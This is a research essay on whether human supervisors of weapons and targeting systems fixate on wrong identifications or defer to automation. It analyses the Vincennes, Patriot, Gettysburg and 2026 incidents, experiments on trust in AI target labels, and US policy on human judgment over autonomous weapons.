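Whether a remedy corrects more diagnoses than it spoils depends on how often first diagnoses are right. Suppose it leads people to correct 40% of their wrong diagnoses and abandon 4% of their right ones. Among 1,000 cases as hard as those in the PULSE study, where junior specialists were right about 35% of the time, it would correct 260 diagnoses and spoil 14. In 1,000 routine cases where 95% of first diagnoses are right, it would correct 20 and spoil 38. The remedy might still be worth using if the 20 patients would otherwise have died and the doctors in the other 38 cases soon returned to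 the right diagnosis. But a trial that used only hard cases would not show that the remedy spoils more diagnoses than it corrects in routine work.

Several of the experiments could not have detected this drawback. In both of Dehais's main experiments, carrying on was always the wrong choice, so they could not measure how often a vanishing display would disrupt someone who was right to carry on. A fair trial would include cases where the first diagnosis is correct but a faulty instrument contradicts it, and would count how many people wrongly change their minds.

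A remedy is less likely to cause vagabonding if it has people run a specific test rather than rethink the situation generally. For example, when the fastest Halden crew shut off the feedwater, the result ruled out the crew's innocent explanation, but it could just as easily have confirmed it.

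## Investigations of mistaken military attacks

A crew that believes it is under attack may have only minutes or seconds to check its diagnosis with a specific test. Inquiries into mistaken attacks also tend to focus on whether people acted properly, which is a separate question from whether they fixated. The same four questions therefore apply to each attack: whether someone had formed a first assessment, had evidence against it, had time to revise it, and persisted anyway. How much of the targeting a machine did also matters, because someone who accepts a machine's classification without checking it shows automation bias and may never have formed a diagnosis of their own.

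### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard.

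The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and altitude. The crew, not Aegis, identified the type of aircraft, and the captain authorized the missile launch by turning a key. Aegis also recorded its data, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) could compare the crew's reports with the system's data from the time.

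The mistake began with a code from a transponder, a device that answers radio queries. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. About three minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was sending only a Mode III code. The sailor had aimed his query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the Mode II code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The reading was easy to believe because F-14s had recently moved to the airport and the crew had received warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend.

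Contrary evidence soon followed. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on aircraft over the ship's internal voice circuit, queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III response. The ship detected no fighter radar. One officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the airline schedule but reported no matching flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

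The plainest evidence was the altitude, which rose continuously from takeoff. Several of the crew came to believe that it was falling:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude that crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one person), 7,700 feet (another) |
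| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |

The tactical information coordinator still had the correct altitude when the aircraft was 15 nautical miles away. He then began calling out that it was descending, and was reportedly yelling by the end. According to the investigation, he made the first of these calls only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The officer advising the captain on air defense passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

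A medical team suggested that the coordinator's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of one account of events misperceive data that conflict with it. The diagnosis fits what happened, but it describes the error more than it explains it.

*The Vicennes incident* explores another possibility, that the crew may have confused two track numbers. The ship first followed the airliner as track 4474 and later as track 4131. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, when it was about 385. If others also called up 4474, they were reading accurate data about the wrong aircraft. However, the published timeline records only this one lookup, which lasted five seconds, and the coordinator's own console would have shown the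 airliner climbing.

Some of the recollections may also have changed afterwards. Several people remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet at or near launch. It had climbed past that altitude minutes earlier, and the recordings show it there again only after the missile hit. But the false reports of a descent cannot all be errors of memory, because the air-defense officer passed them to the captain before the launch.

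The crew's warnings to the airliner made its silence look more suspicious than it was. On the military distress frequency, the crew addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had no reason to think the warnings were meant for him. On the international frequency, they addressed an "unknown aircraft", and the investigators found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the crew meant. The captain still counted the lack of a reply among his reasons for firing.

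The crew's recent experience was misleading too. In the month before the attack, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were commercial. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures understated the share of commercial traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in one week that July, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled on the day of the attack.

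Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistakes had not been critical. In his review of the investigation, he pointed out that an attacker could send a Mode III code or no code, and could attack from 13,000 feet. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the crew would still have had an unidentified aircraft that they assumed to be hostile. This is a good argument that the airliner's transponder code could not have shown that it was harmless. It is less convincing about altitude, because an airliner would climb steadily along an airway, and Crowe accepted that the reports of a descent might have confirmed a developing decision to fire.

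The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, offers a partial comparison. Some of its crew judged the aircraft to be a regular airline flight carrying pilgrims. Its captain considered the aircraft no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He therefore made the right decision, though he may not have identified the aircraft correctly. But the Sides was not under fire, and its crew had not seen a Mode II code.

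The behavior of the tactical information coordinator and the air-defense officer is consistent with fixation. They accepted the F-14 identification for more than three minutes, and although their consoles could show the correct altitude, they either misreported it or did not look. Lack of time does not fully explain the error, because the ship's report still described a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet nine and a half hours later, when nobody was in danger. However, the crew had an obvious motive to believe they had been right.

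The captain's case is different, because wrong reports and lack of time explain his decision better than fixation does. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of it on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude as it changed. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held off at that point because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, which suggests he was still open to evidence.

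Automation bias explains very little here, because the crew trusted one another more than the system. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attribute an "unacceptable number" of such friendly-fire attacks to misclassified tracks.

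Patriot's software uses built-in rules to infer what an object is from its movement, which the radar measures. If an aircraft's flight fits the rules for a missile, the operator's display shows it as a missile. The operator normally cannot see the aircraft itself, so checking only the same display may repeat the error.

In both Gulf wars, crews used Patriot against ballistic missiles in what Hawley and colleagues call a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. Hawley and colleagues also reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At the fifth level, the computer acts only if the operator approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, so an attack goes ahead if the operator is still undecided when that time runs out.

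Patriot's automatic mode resembles the sixth level or higher. In this mode, an operator can accept a wrong classification by doing nothing, without having formed a diagnosis. If the operator has only seconds to veto, there is also little time to encounter contrary evidence and explain it away.

The first error in these attacks was the system's misclassification of tracks. If the operators could have checked the classification and did not, they showed automation bias, and if they had no time to check, the system left them unable to supervise it. Calling them fixated would require evidence that they kept to the classification despite good reason to doubt it. The misclassification alone is not such evidence, and the general description of the automatic mode does not show exactly how each battery came to fire.

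### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a mistake much like that of the Vincennes. It fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

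The Navy released its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the team in the ship's combat information center believed the jets were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything still flying towards the carrier looked hostile.

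Several failures hid the jets' identity. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which recognizes friendly aircraft by their transponder replies, was malfunctioning. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports repeated failures of Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, and a radar problem on the early-warning aircraft overhead. The Gettysburg had also reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The jets appeared as "unknown" on the ship's screens.

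A new team had just come on duty and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty. Because of the fault, the missing friendly replies meant very little, like the silence of the radiation detectors at Halden. The team had little of a fresh observer's advantage because it took over a misleading display without being warned about the fault.

Investigators found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This is a different form of automation bias from Patriot's. Automation handled much of the tracking and display, but the equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly. The crew themselves then identified the jets as missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

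The public accounts give less detail about the cues that contradicted the crew's belief. The Washington Times reports "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft to be friendly, but does not list them. The captain, Justin Hodges, knew that commanders had switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships, because he had called his superiors to object. He therefore had reason to expect friendly jets in the air later that night, but would not have known from this where these two were.

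Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the attack. This appears to meet two parts of the test, but the finding covers people on several ships, so one person may have had the right information while another held the wrong belief. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the attack to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

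The best evidence of persistence comes from the shooting. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on what the crew had identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, and the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. It is unclear whether the call came before the second launch. TWZ describes calls to cease fire as "ignored or unheard". The crew may have been fixated if it heard the calls and dismissed them, but unheard calls would have given it no chance to reconsider.

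Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information" available. They knew whose aircraft these were when they assembled this information, so hindsight may have made the cues look clearer than they did in the control room. Because their verdict concerns the quality of the decision, it also does not establish how long anyone had held the belief behind it. Masking and automation bias are well supported. Fixation is possible, but showing it would require a timeline of what the captain and his team saw before each launch, comparable to the one for the Vincennes.

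### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

Three American F-15s went down over Kuwait in the early weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, counts all three as friendly-fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites sources who attribute the loss of one pilot's jet to Kuwaiti fire. Even if they are right, their account identifies only who fired, not what the shooters believed, what evidence they had or how much of the targeting was automated.

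On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Slayton reports that two days later US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, gave "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" as the preliminary cause. The command said the incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks and that a full investigation was under way. It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's persistent misidentification, a wrong label from a sensor or a mistake made in a second. This evidence is not enough to classify any of the four aircraft.

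### The school in Minab

On the first day of the same war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

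The wall suggests that the attackers may have used an old record that still counted the school as part of the base. If so, the record was at least nine years out of date. But a missile aimed at the base could also have missed, or someone could have misread recent images. The school's location also does not show whether an artificial intelligence system proposed the building as a target, helped to rank it or had nothing to do with its selection. Establishing this would require the history of the target record, including who or what last changed it and when.

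If an old record caused the attack, the person who launched the missile was probably not fixated, because they may have had no opportunity to revise their belief. Suppose an operator's screen labels a building "military" because of a database entry made before the wall went up. Rereading the label would only show the operator the same entry, so they would not be holding on to a belief against evidence.

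Someone earlier in the process could still have been fixated. An analyst might have looked at new images, noticed the wall and explained it away as a change inside the base, which would count as fixation even if it happened months before the attack. If nobody looked at new images, the failure was in keeping the record up to date, and training the operator to doubt a first impression would do little to prevent it. The operator would need the date of the record and a recent source that did not depend on it.

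The role of AI is clearer in an American strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze images and video, detected a vehicle that people had missed. A ground commander then called in the attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. This sequence of events does not show whether the commander had evidence that the men were civilians, or time to consider it. Correctly detecting a vehicle also does not establish that the people inside are a lawful target.

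### Which attacks meet the test

The answer can differ between people on the same ship, so the classifications apply to individuals where the evidence allows:

| Attack | What was automated | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: coordinator and air-defense officer | Tracking and display | Fixation |
| Vincennes: captain | Tracking and display | Wrong reports and lack of time |
| Patriot, 2003 | Tracking, classification and, in automatic mode, firing | Machine misclassification, with automation bias or lack of time |
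| Gettysburg | Much of the tracking and display | Masking and automation bias; fixation unproven |
| F-15s and F-16, 2026 | Not established | Cannot be classified |
| Minab | Not established | Possibly old data; cannot be classified |
| Barisha, 2019 | Detection of the vehicle | Cannot be classified |

Only the Vincennes case clearly meets the test for fixation, but it is also the only case here with a published, nearly second-by-second comparison of the crew's reports and the system's data. The lack of other clear cases therefore doesn't show that fixation is rare in mistaken attacks. Without the system's tapes, the Vincennes investigators would have had several witnesses who agreed that the aircraft was descending, and might have concluded that the crew had responded reasonably to what they saw.

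## Experiments on people who supervise automated target identification

The public record of the Gettysburg attack does not show what each person believed at each moment. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for their judgment before and after they receive a machine's identification. Some experiments on target identification test whether people keep their first judgment. Others test whether they accept the machine's identification, or whether they abandon a sound judgment because the machine's identification differs.

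Automation bias can overlap with fixation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias broadly enough to include favoring a system's output despite contradictory information. A person who does that for several minutes is fixated on the machine's diagnosis, whereas a person who accepts a wrong label in two seconds and moves on shows only automation bias.

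### When the machine judges first

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had eighteen people decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. An automated aid either presented the relevant information or also recommended a choice. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

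Correct help made people faster. With the more reliable aid, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the less reliable aid, both kinds of error did harm. The most likely reason is that a recommendation lets people skip comparing the options themselves, and they have more grounds to do so when the aid is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), similarly found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

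In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a simulated drone. A frame appeared around each object, red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants then had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew that the AI made mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

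In dim light, participants were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 43.5% of the time when the frame was the wrong color, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When the AI had misled them, even their most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time. Brain recordings suggested that people who followed a wrong label had still registered the difference between targets and non-targets. If so, the error arose after perception, but a brain response does not show that a person was aware of the contrary evidence.

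In a second paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared a fast but less accurate AI with a slower, more accurate one, apparently using the same 17 people. When the AI misled them, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay helped because people could form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. The AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, but people should trust a less accurate AI less, so the fast AI's lower accuracy is unlikely to explain why they followed it more.

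With so few participants, the 11-point gap is only suggestive. The two papers also report results for teams of up to eight, but these come from simulations that combine the answers of people who worked alone. Baker and colleagues add that real operators would probably also be controlling the drone, which could make the AI's errors more or less harmful.

### When the machine contradicts a person

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people commit to an answer before a robot gave its own. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. After the robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again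 and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had described itself as fallible but able to process such images. It actually did not process them, and it disagreed with participants at random half the time.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification was right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

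The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed their identifications in 65% to 69% of disagreements, whether the robot looked and spoke like a person or was a machine that displayed its verdict as text.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it did make people less accurate. But participants had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing, because they never learned whether any answer was right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed half the time, but that would have been weak evidence of guessing. If the robot's and the person's errors were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about a third of rounds, and in six or more of the 12 rounds in about 16% of sessions.

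Participants were also unsure of their answers. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had earlier rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed it. After reversing, confidence averaged 48, so the robot had not convinced them. Participants could not check the marked image again, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes the robot is better and cannot recheck the image has good reason to switch.

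When the robot disagreed, the students abandoned their incorrect identifications more often than their correct ones (about 72% versus 53%, calculated from the published percentages). Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency online, but their online figures are hard to reconcile with it. If people had abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, but it fell further.

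In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot was less able to persuade them to attack than to call off an attack. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bore no resemblance to military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and that the experiments need repeating with trained people.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

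Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

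Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their answer, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the robot experiments. Random advice should contradict a two-choice answer about half the time, so respondents probably reversed at most about 46% of the answers it contradicted.

In the practice rounds, which had no time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to defend their first answers. Those who got every practice round right later switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This fits the idea that people who are sure of their own skill are harder to sway.

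Horowitz and Kahn's best-known result relates people's background in AI to how often they switched their answers after AI advice. The predicted rate of switching was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but these figures include switches to correct advice as well as to wrong advice. They acknowledge that they tested a single military task on the general public.

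Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice at a predicted rate of 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

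The paper also reports that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this comparison is probably misleading. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the 516 rounds in the analysis, and civilians in 45.1% of 1,592. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although Kahn and colleagues say they selected disagreements. A cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

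The same problem makes the switching rates for wrong advice too low, because people who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. The real gap between the groups may therefore be larger than the published one.

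The cadets' training is only one possible explanation for the gap. They were also better at the task, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. And they took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time many people had become more familiar with AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the cause. Their design also does not test a common form of automation bias, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

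Other research gives some reason to doubt that people generally defer to machines. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, though this depended heavily on context. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as a military example, writing that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an airliner. But the crew made the identification themselves, disregarding the correct altitude on their displays.

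### Operators who did not notice the battery

Some experiments use a targeting task but do not test trust in a machine's identification. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, studied 13 French defense staff with experience operating robots. During a target inspection, the robot's battery ran low and the robot began to drive itself home, much as in the trial in which Dehais and colleagues blanked the camera picture.

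Here the camera picture stayed on, and nine of the 13 kept taking back control to finish the inspection, although they had practiced letting the robot go. All nine said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. Eye tracking supports their accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery display, while all four who let the robot go looked at it. The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera picture.

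The operators showed cognitive lock-up on their own task. The robot did not identify the target, so they did not have to choose between its identification and their own. The robot rolled away whenever they released the joystick, which was a cue that something had changed. This surprised them, but most struggled to regain control and never found out why the robot was moving away.

Dehais and colleagues think the conflict caused stress that narrowed the operators' attention. During the failure, the nine operators who persisted had heart rates averaging about 17 beats a minute above their resting level, while the other four averaged about three beats above theirs. But those four had been looking around the screen more since the start of the mission, so they may have just been better at monitoring. Dehais and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small and that only one kind of failure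 created a conflict. Nine out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of persisting from about 39% to 91%.

### Why people yield here and persist elsewhere

The robot experiments seem to contradict the research on faults. Logsdail's anesthetist kept his diagnosis while his patient turned blue, whereas most students in the laboratory dropped their initial judgments because a robot disagreed. Differences between the situations explain much of this contrast, so it need not mean that people are stubborn when handling faults and submissive to machines.

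One difference is that participants had to choose again after hearing the contrary opinion, so they couldn't overlook it or put off thinking about it. Nobody asks an anesthetist or a reactor crew after each new reading whether they want to change their diagnosis. The ground-robot operators got no such prompt either, and most of them persisted.

The robot's disagreement also identified the alternative, because there were only two possible answers, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had to work out what several scattered cues meant together. The medical AI trials also suggest that a specific alternative helps people change their minds, since physicians often changed a diagnosis when an AI offered another one.

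Confidence probably matters too. An anesthetist who has recognized a familiar pattern and begun treatment has more reason to trust his judgment than someone recalling a symbol that appeared for less than a second. In both the robot experiments and the nine-country survey, people with less confidence or lower practice scores switched their answers more often. But confidence was not randomly assigned, and people may have felt unsure because the image was hard, in which case taking advice was sensible.

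Being able to check the evidence may matter as much as confidence in whether people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts them. The cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide, seem to have given up about one in nine of their correct answers after a contradiction, while the students in the laboratory, who could check nothing, gave up about half. The tasks and the people also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis that a better experiment could test.

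The benefit of judging first is less clear. People in the drone task did somewhat better when the AI's verdict came late, but the students all committed to answers before the robot spoke and still abandoned most of them. Forming a view first may help only if the person has enough evidence to be fairly sure of it.

It is also unclear whether people were deferring to a machine in particular. The robot experiments had no human adviser for comparison. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested. When both advisers were still in testing, people changed their answers more often for the AI. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and a human, but nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested.

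Selection also explains part of the contrast, because accident reports leave out most of the crews who revised their assessment in time, while experiments include every participant.

Both results could come from the same habit of accepting whichever judgment seems most credible and then failing to check it against the evidence. An experienced anesthetist usually finds their own judgment most credible, while a volunteer with a poor view of the target may find the machine's more credible. If so, a person who has accepted a machine's label could defend it as stubbornly as their own diagnosis. These experiments can't test that, because each round ended soon after the person accepted the label.

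### Evidence that arrives after the label

In the most important missing experiment, an automated system would identify a target, and contrary evidence would then build up over several minutes. An aircraft labeled hostile might climb steadily, follow an airline route and match a scheduled flight. The experimenters would record when participants noticed each cue and when, if ever, they gave up the label.

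Such an experiment could define persistence without hindsight, because the researchers would control how strong the evidence was. For example, a system's "hostile" labels might be right 90% of the time, and each independent contrary cue might be three times as likely to come from a civilian aircraft as from a hostile one. The probability that the aircraft is hostile would then fall to 75% after one cue, 50% after two, 25% after three and below 4% after five. Someone who keeps the label after one cue is being reasonable, but someone who still accepts it after five is persisting against strong evidence, even if the aircraft turns out to be hostile.

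The experimenters would randomly vary who named the target to test whether people find it harder to give up a machine's label than their own. The system would name the target in a third of the runs, a colleague in another third, and the participant in the rest, all from the same early cues. In many of the runs, the label would have to be right despite some evidence against it.

Experimenters should not keep asking participants whether they want to revise their judgment, because asking prompts them to reconsider. They could track eye movements to distinguish people who never looked at a contrary cue from those who looked and dismissed it. Participants should include serving operators who know the system well, because students and cadets have not spent months watching it identify targets correctly.

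Another version of the experiment could have the system explain its classification, which the AI and robots in these experiments did not do. An explanation might help, because a person who knows the system relied on an aircraft's speed can check the speed. It could also make a wrong label more persuasive. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred to it blindly. An explanation given at the start would go out of date as new evidence arrived, so the experiment would need to compare it with one the system kept updating.

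## Which conditions carry over to supervising autonomous targeting

Without an experiment like that, the best way to judge whether weapon supervisors will fixate is to compare their work with that of reactor crews, anesthetists and pilots. Several conditions that misled those people also exist in targeting, and others take a different form. Targeting also involves an enemy who wants the supervisor to be wrong, which has no real equivalent in a power plant.

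### Approving an attack or vetoing one

The main American rules on human supervision are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input. It counts as operator-supervised if an operator can stop its attacks.

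With one of these weapons, the supervisor approves targets before an attack. With the other, the supervisor monitors the weapon and can veto what it does. If the supervisor is still undecided when time runs out, the first weapon does not attack, but the second does.

An operator can approve targets with little independent judgment. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The weapon still fits this definition if the operator agrees to every target the software identifies, although a separate rule requires operators to take appropriate care. According to an article in Just Security, people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons.

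Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Standards elsewhere are about as general. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

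The directive is more specific about the controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must show them the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant personnel must also be able to understand and audit the data sources. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the screen to show the second most likely identification. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this may not require that they be able to stop it before the first shot.

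Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they target equipment rather than people, though they must still meet the rules on testing and interfaces. The exemption is understandable, because a slower defense might not stop the incoming missiles, but it applies when a supervisor has the least time and the most to watch.

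This version of the directive took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so newer rules may differ. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

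### An early label and later doubts

At Three Mile Island, a prominent early reading misled the crew, while the signs of the leak were weaker and scattered. A machine's identification of a target can mislead a supervisor in the same way, because it appears early, in one place, and looks like a conclusion. Evidence against it, such as an aircraft's steady climb or a matching airline schedule, may come later and from several sources.

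This condition carries over, but it is unknown whether supervisors would persist with a wrong label as the crew did with a wrong diagnosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring which found that people agree more often with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. That finding concerns people's first response to a label, so it does not show how they would respond to five minutes of contrary evidence.

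### Three screens, one track

A supervisor who doubts a label may look for confirmation on another screen. This helps only if the second screen uses a different source. Systems can combine measurements from several sensors into a fused track, a single running estimate of where an object is, how it is moving and perhaps what it is. If both screens draw on that track, they will agree even if the track is wrong.

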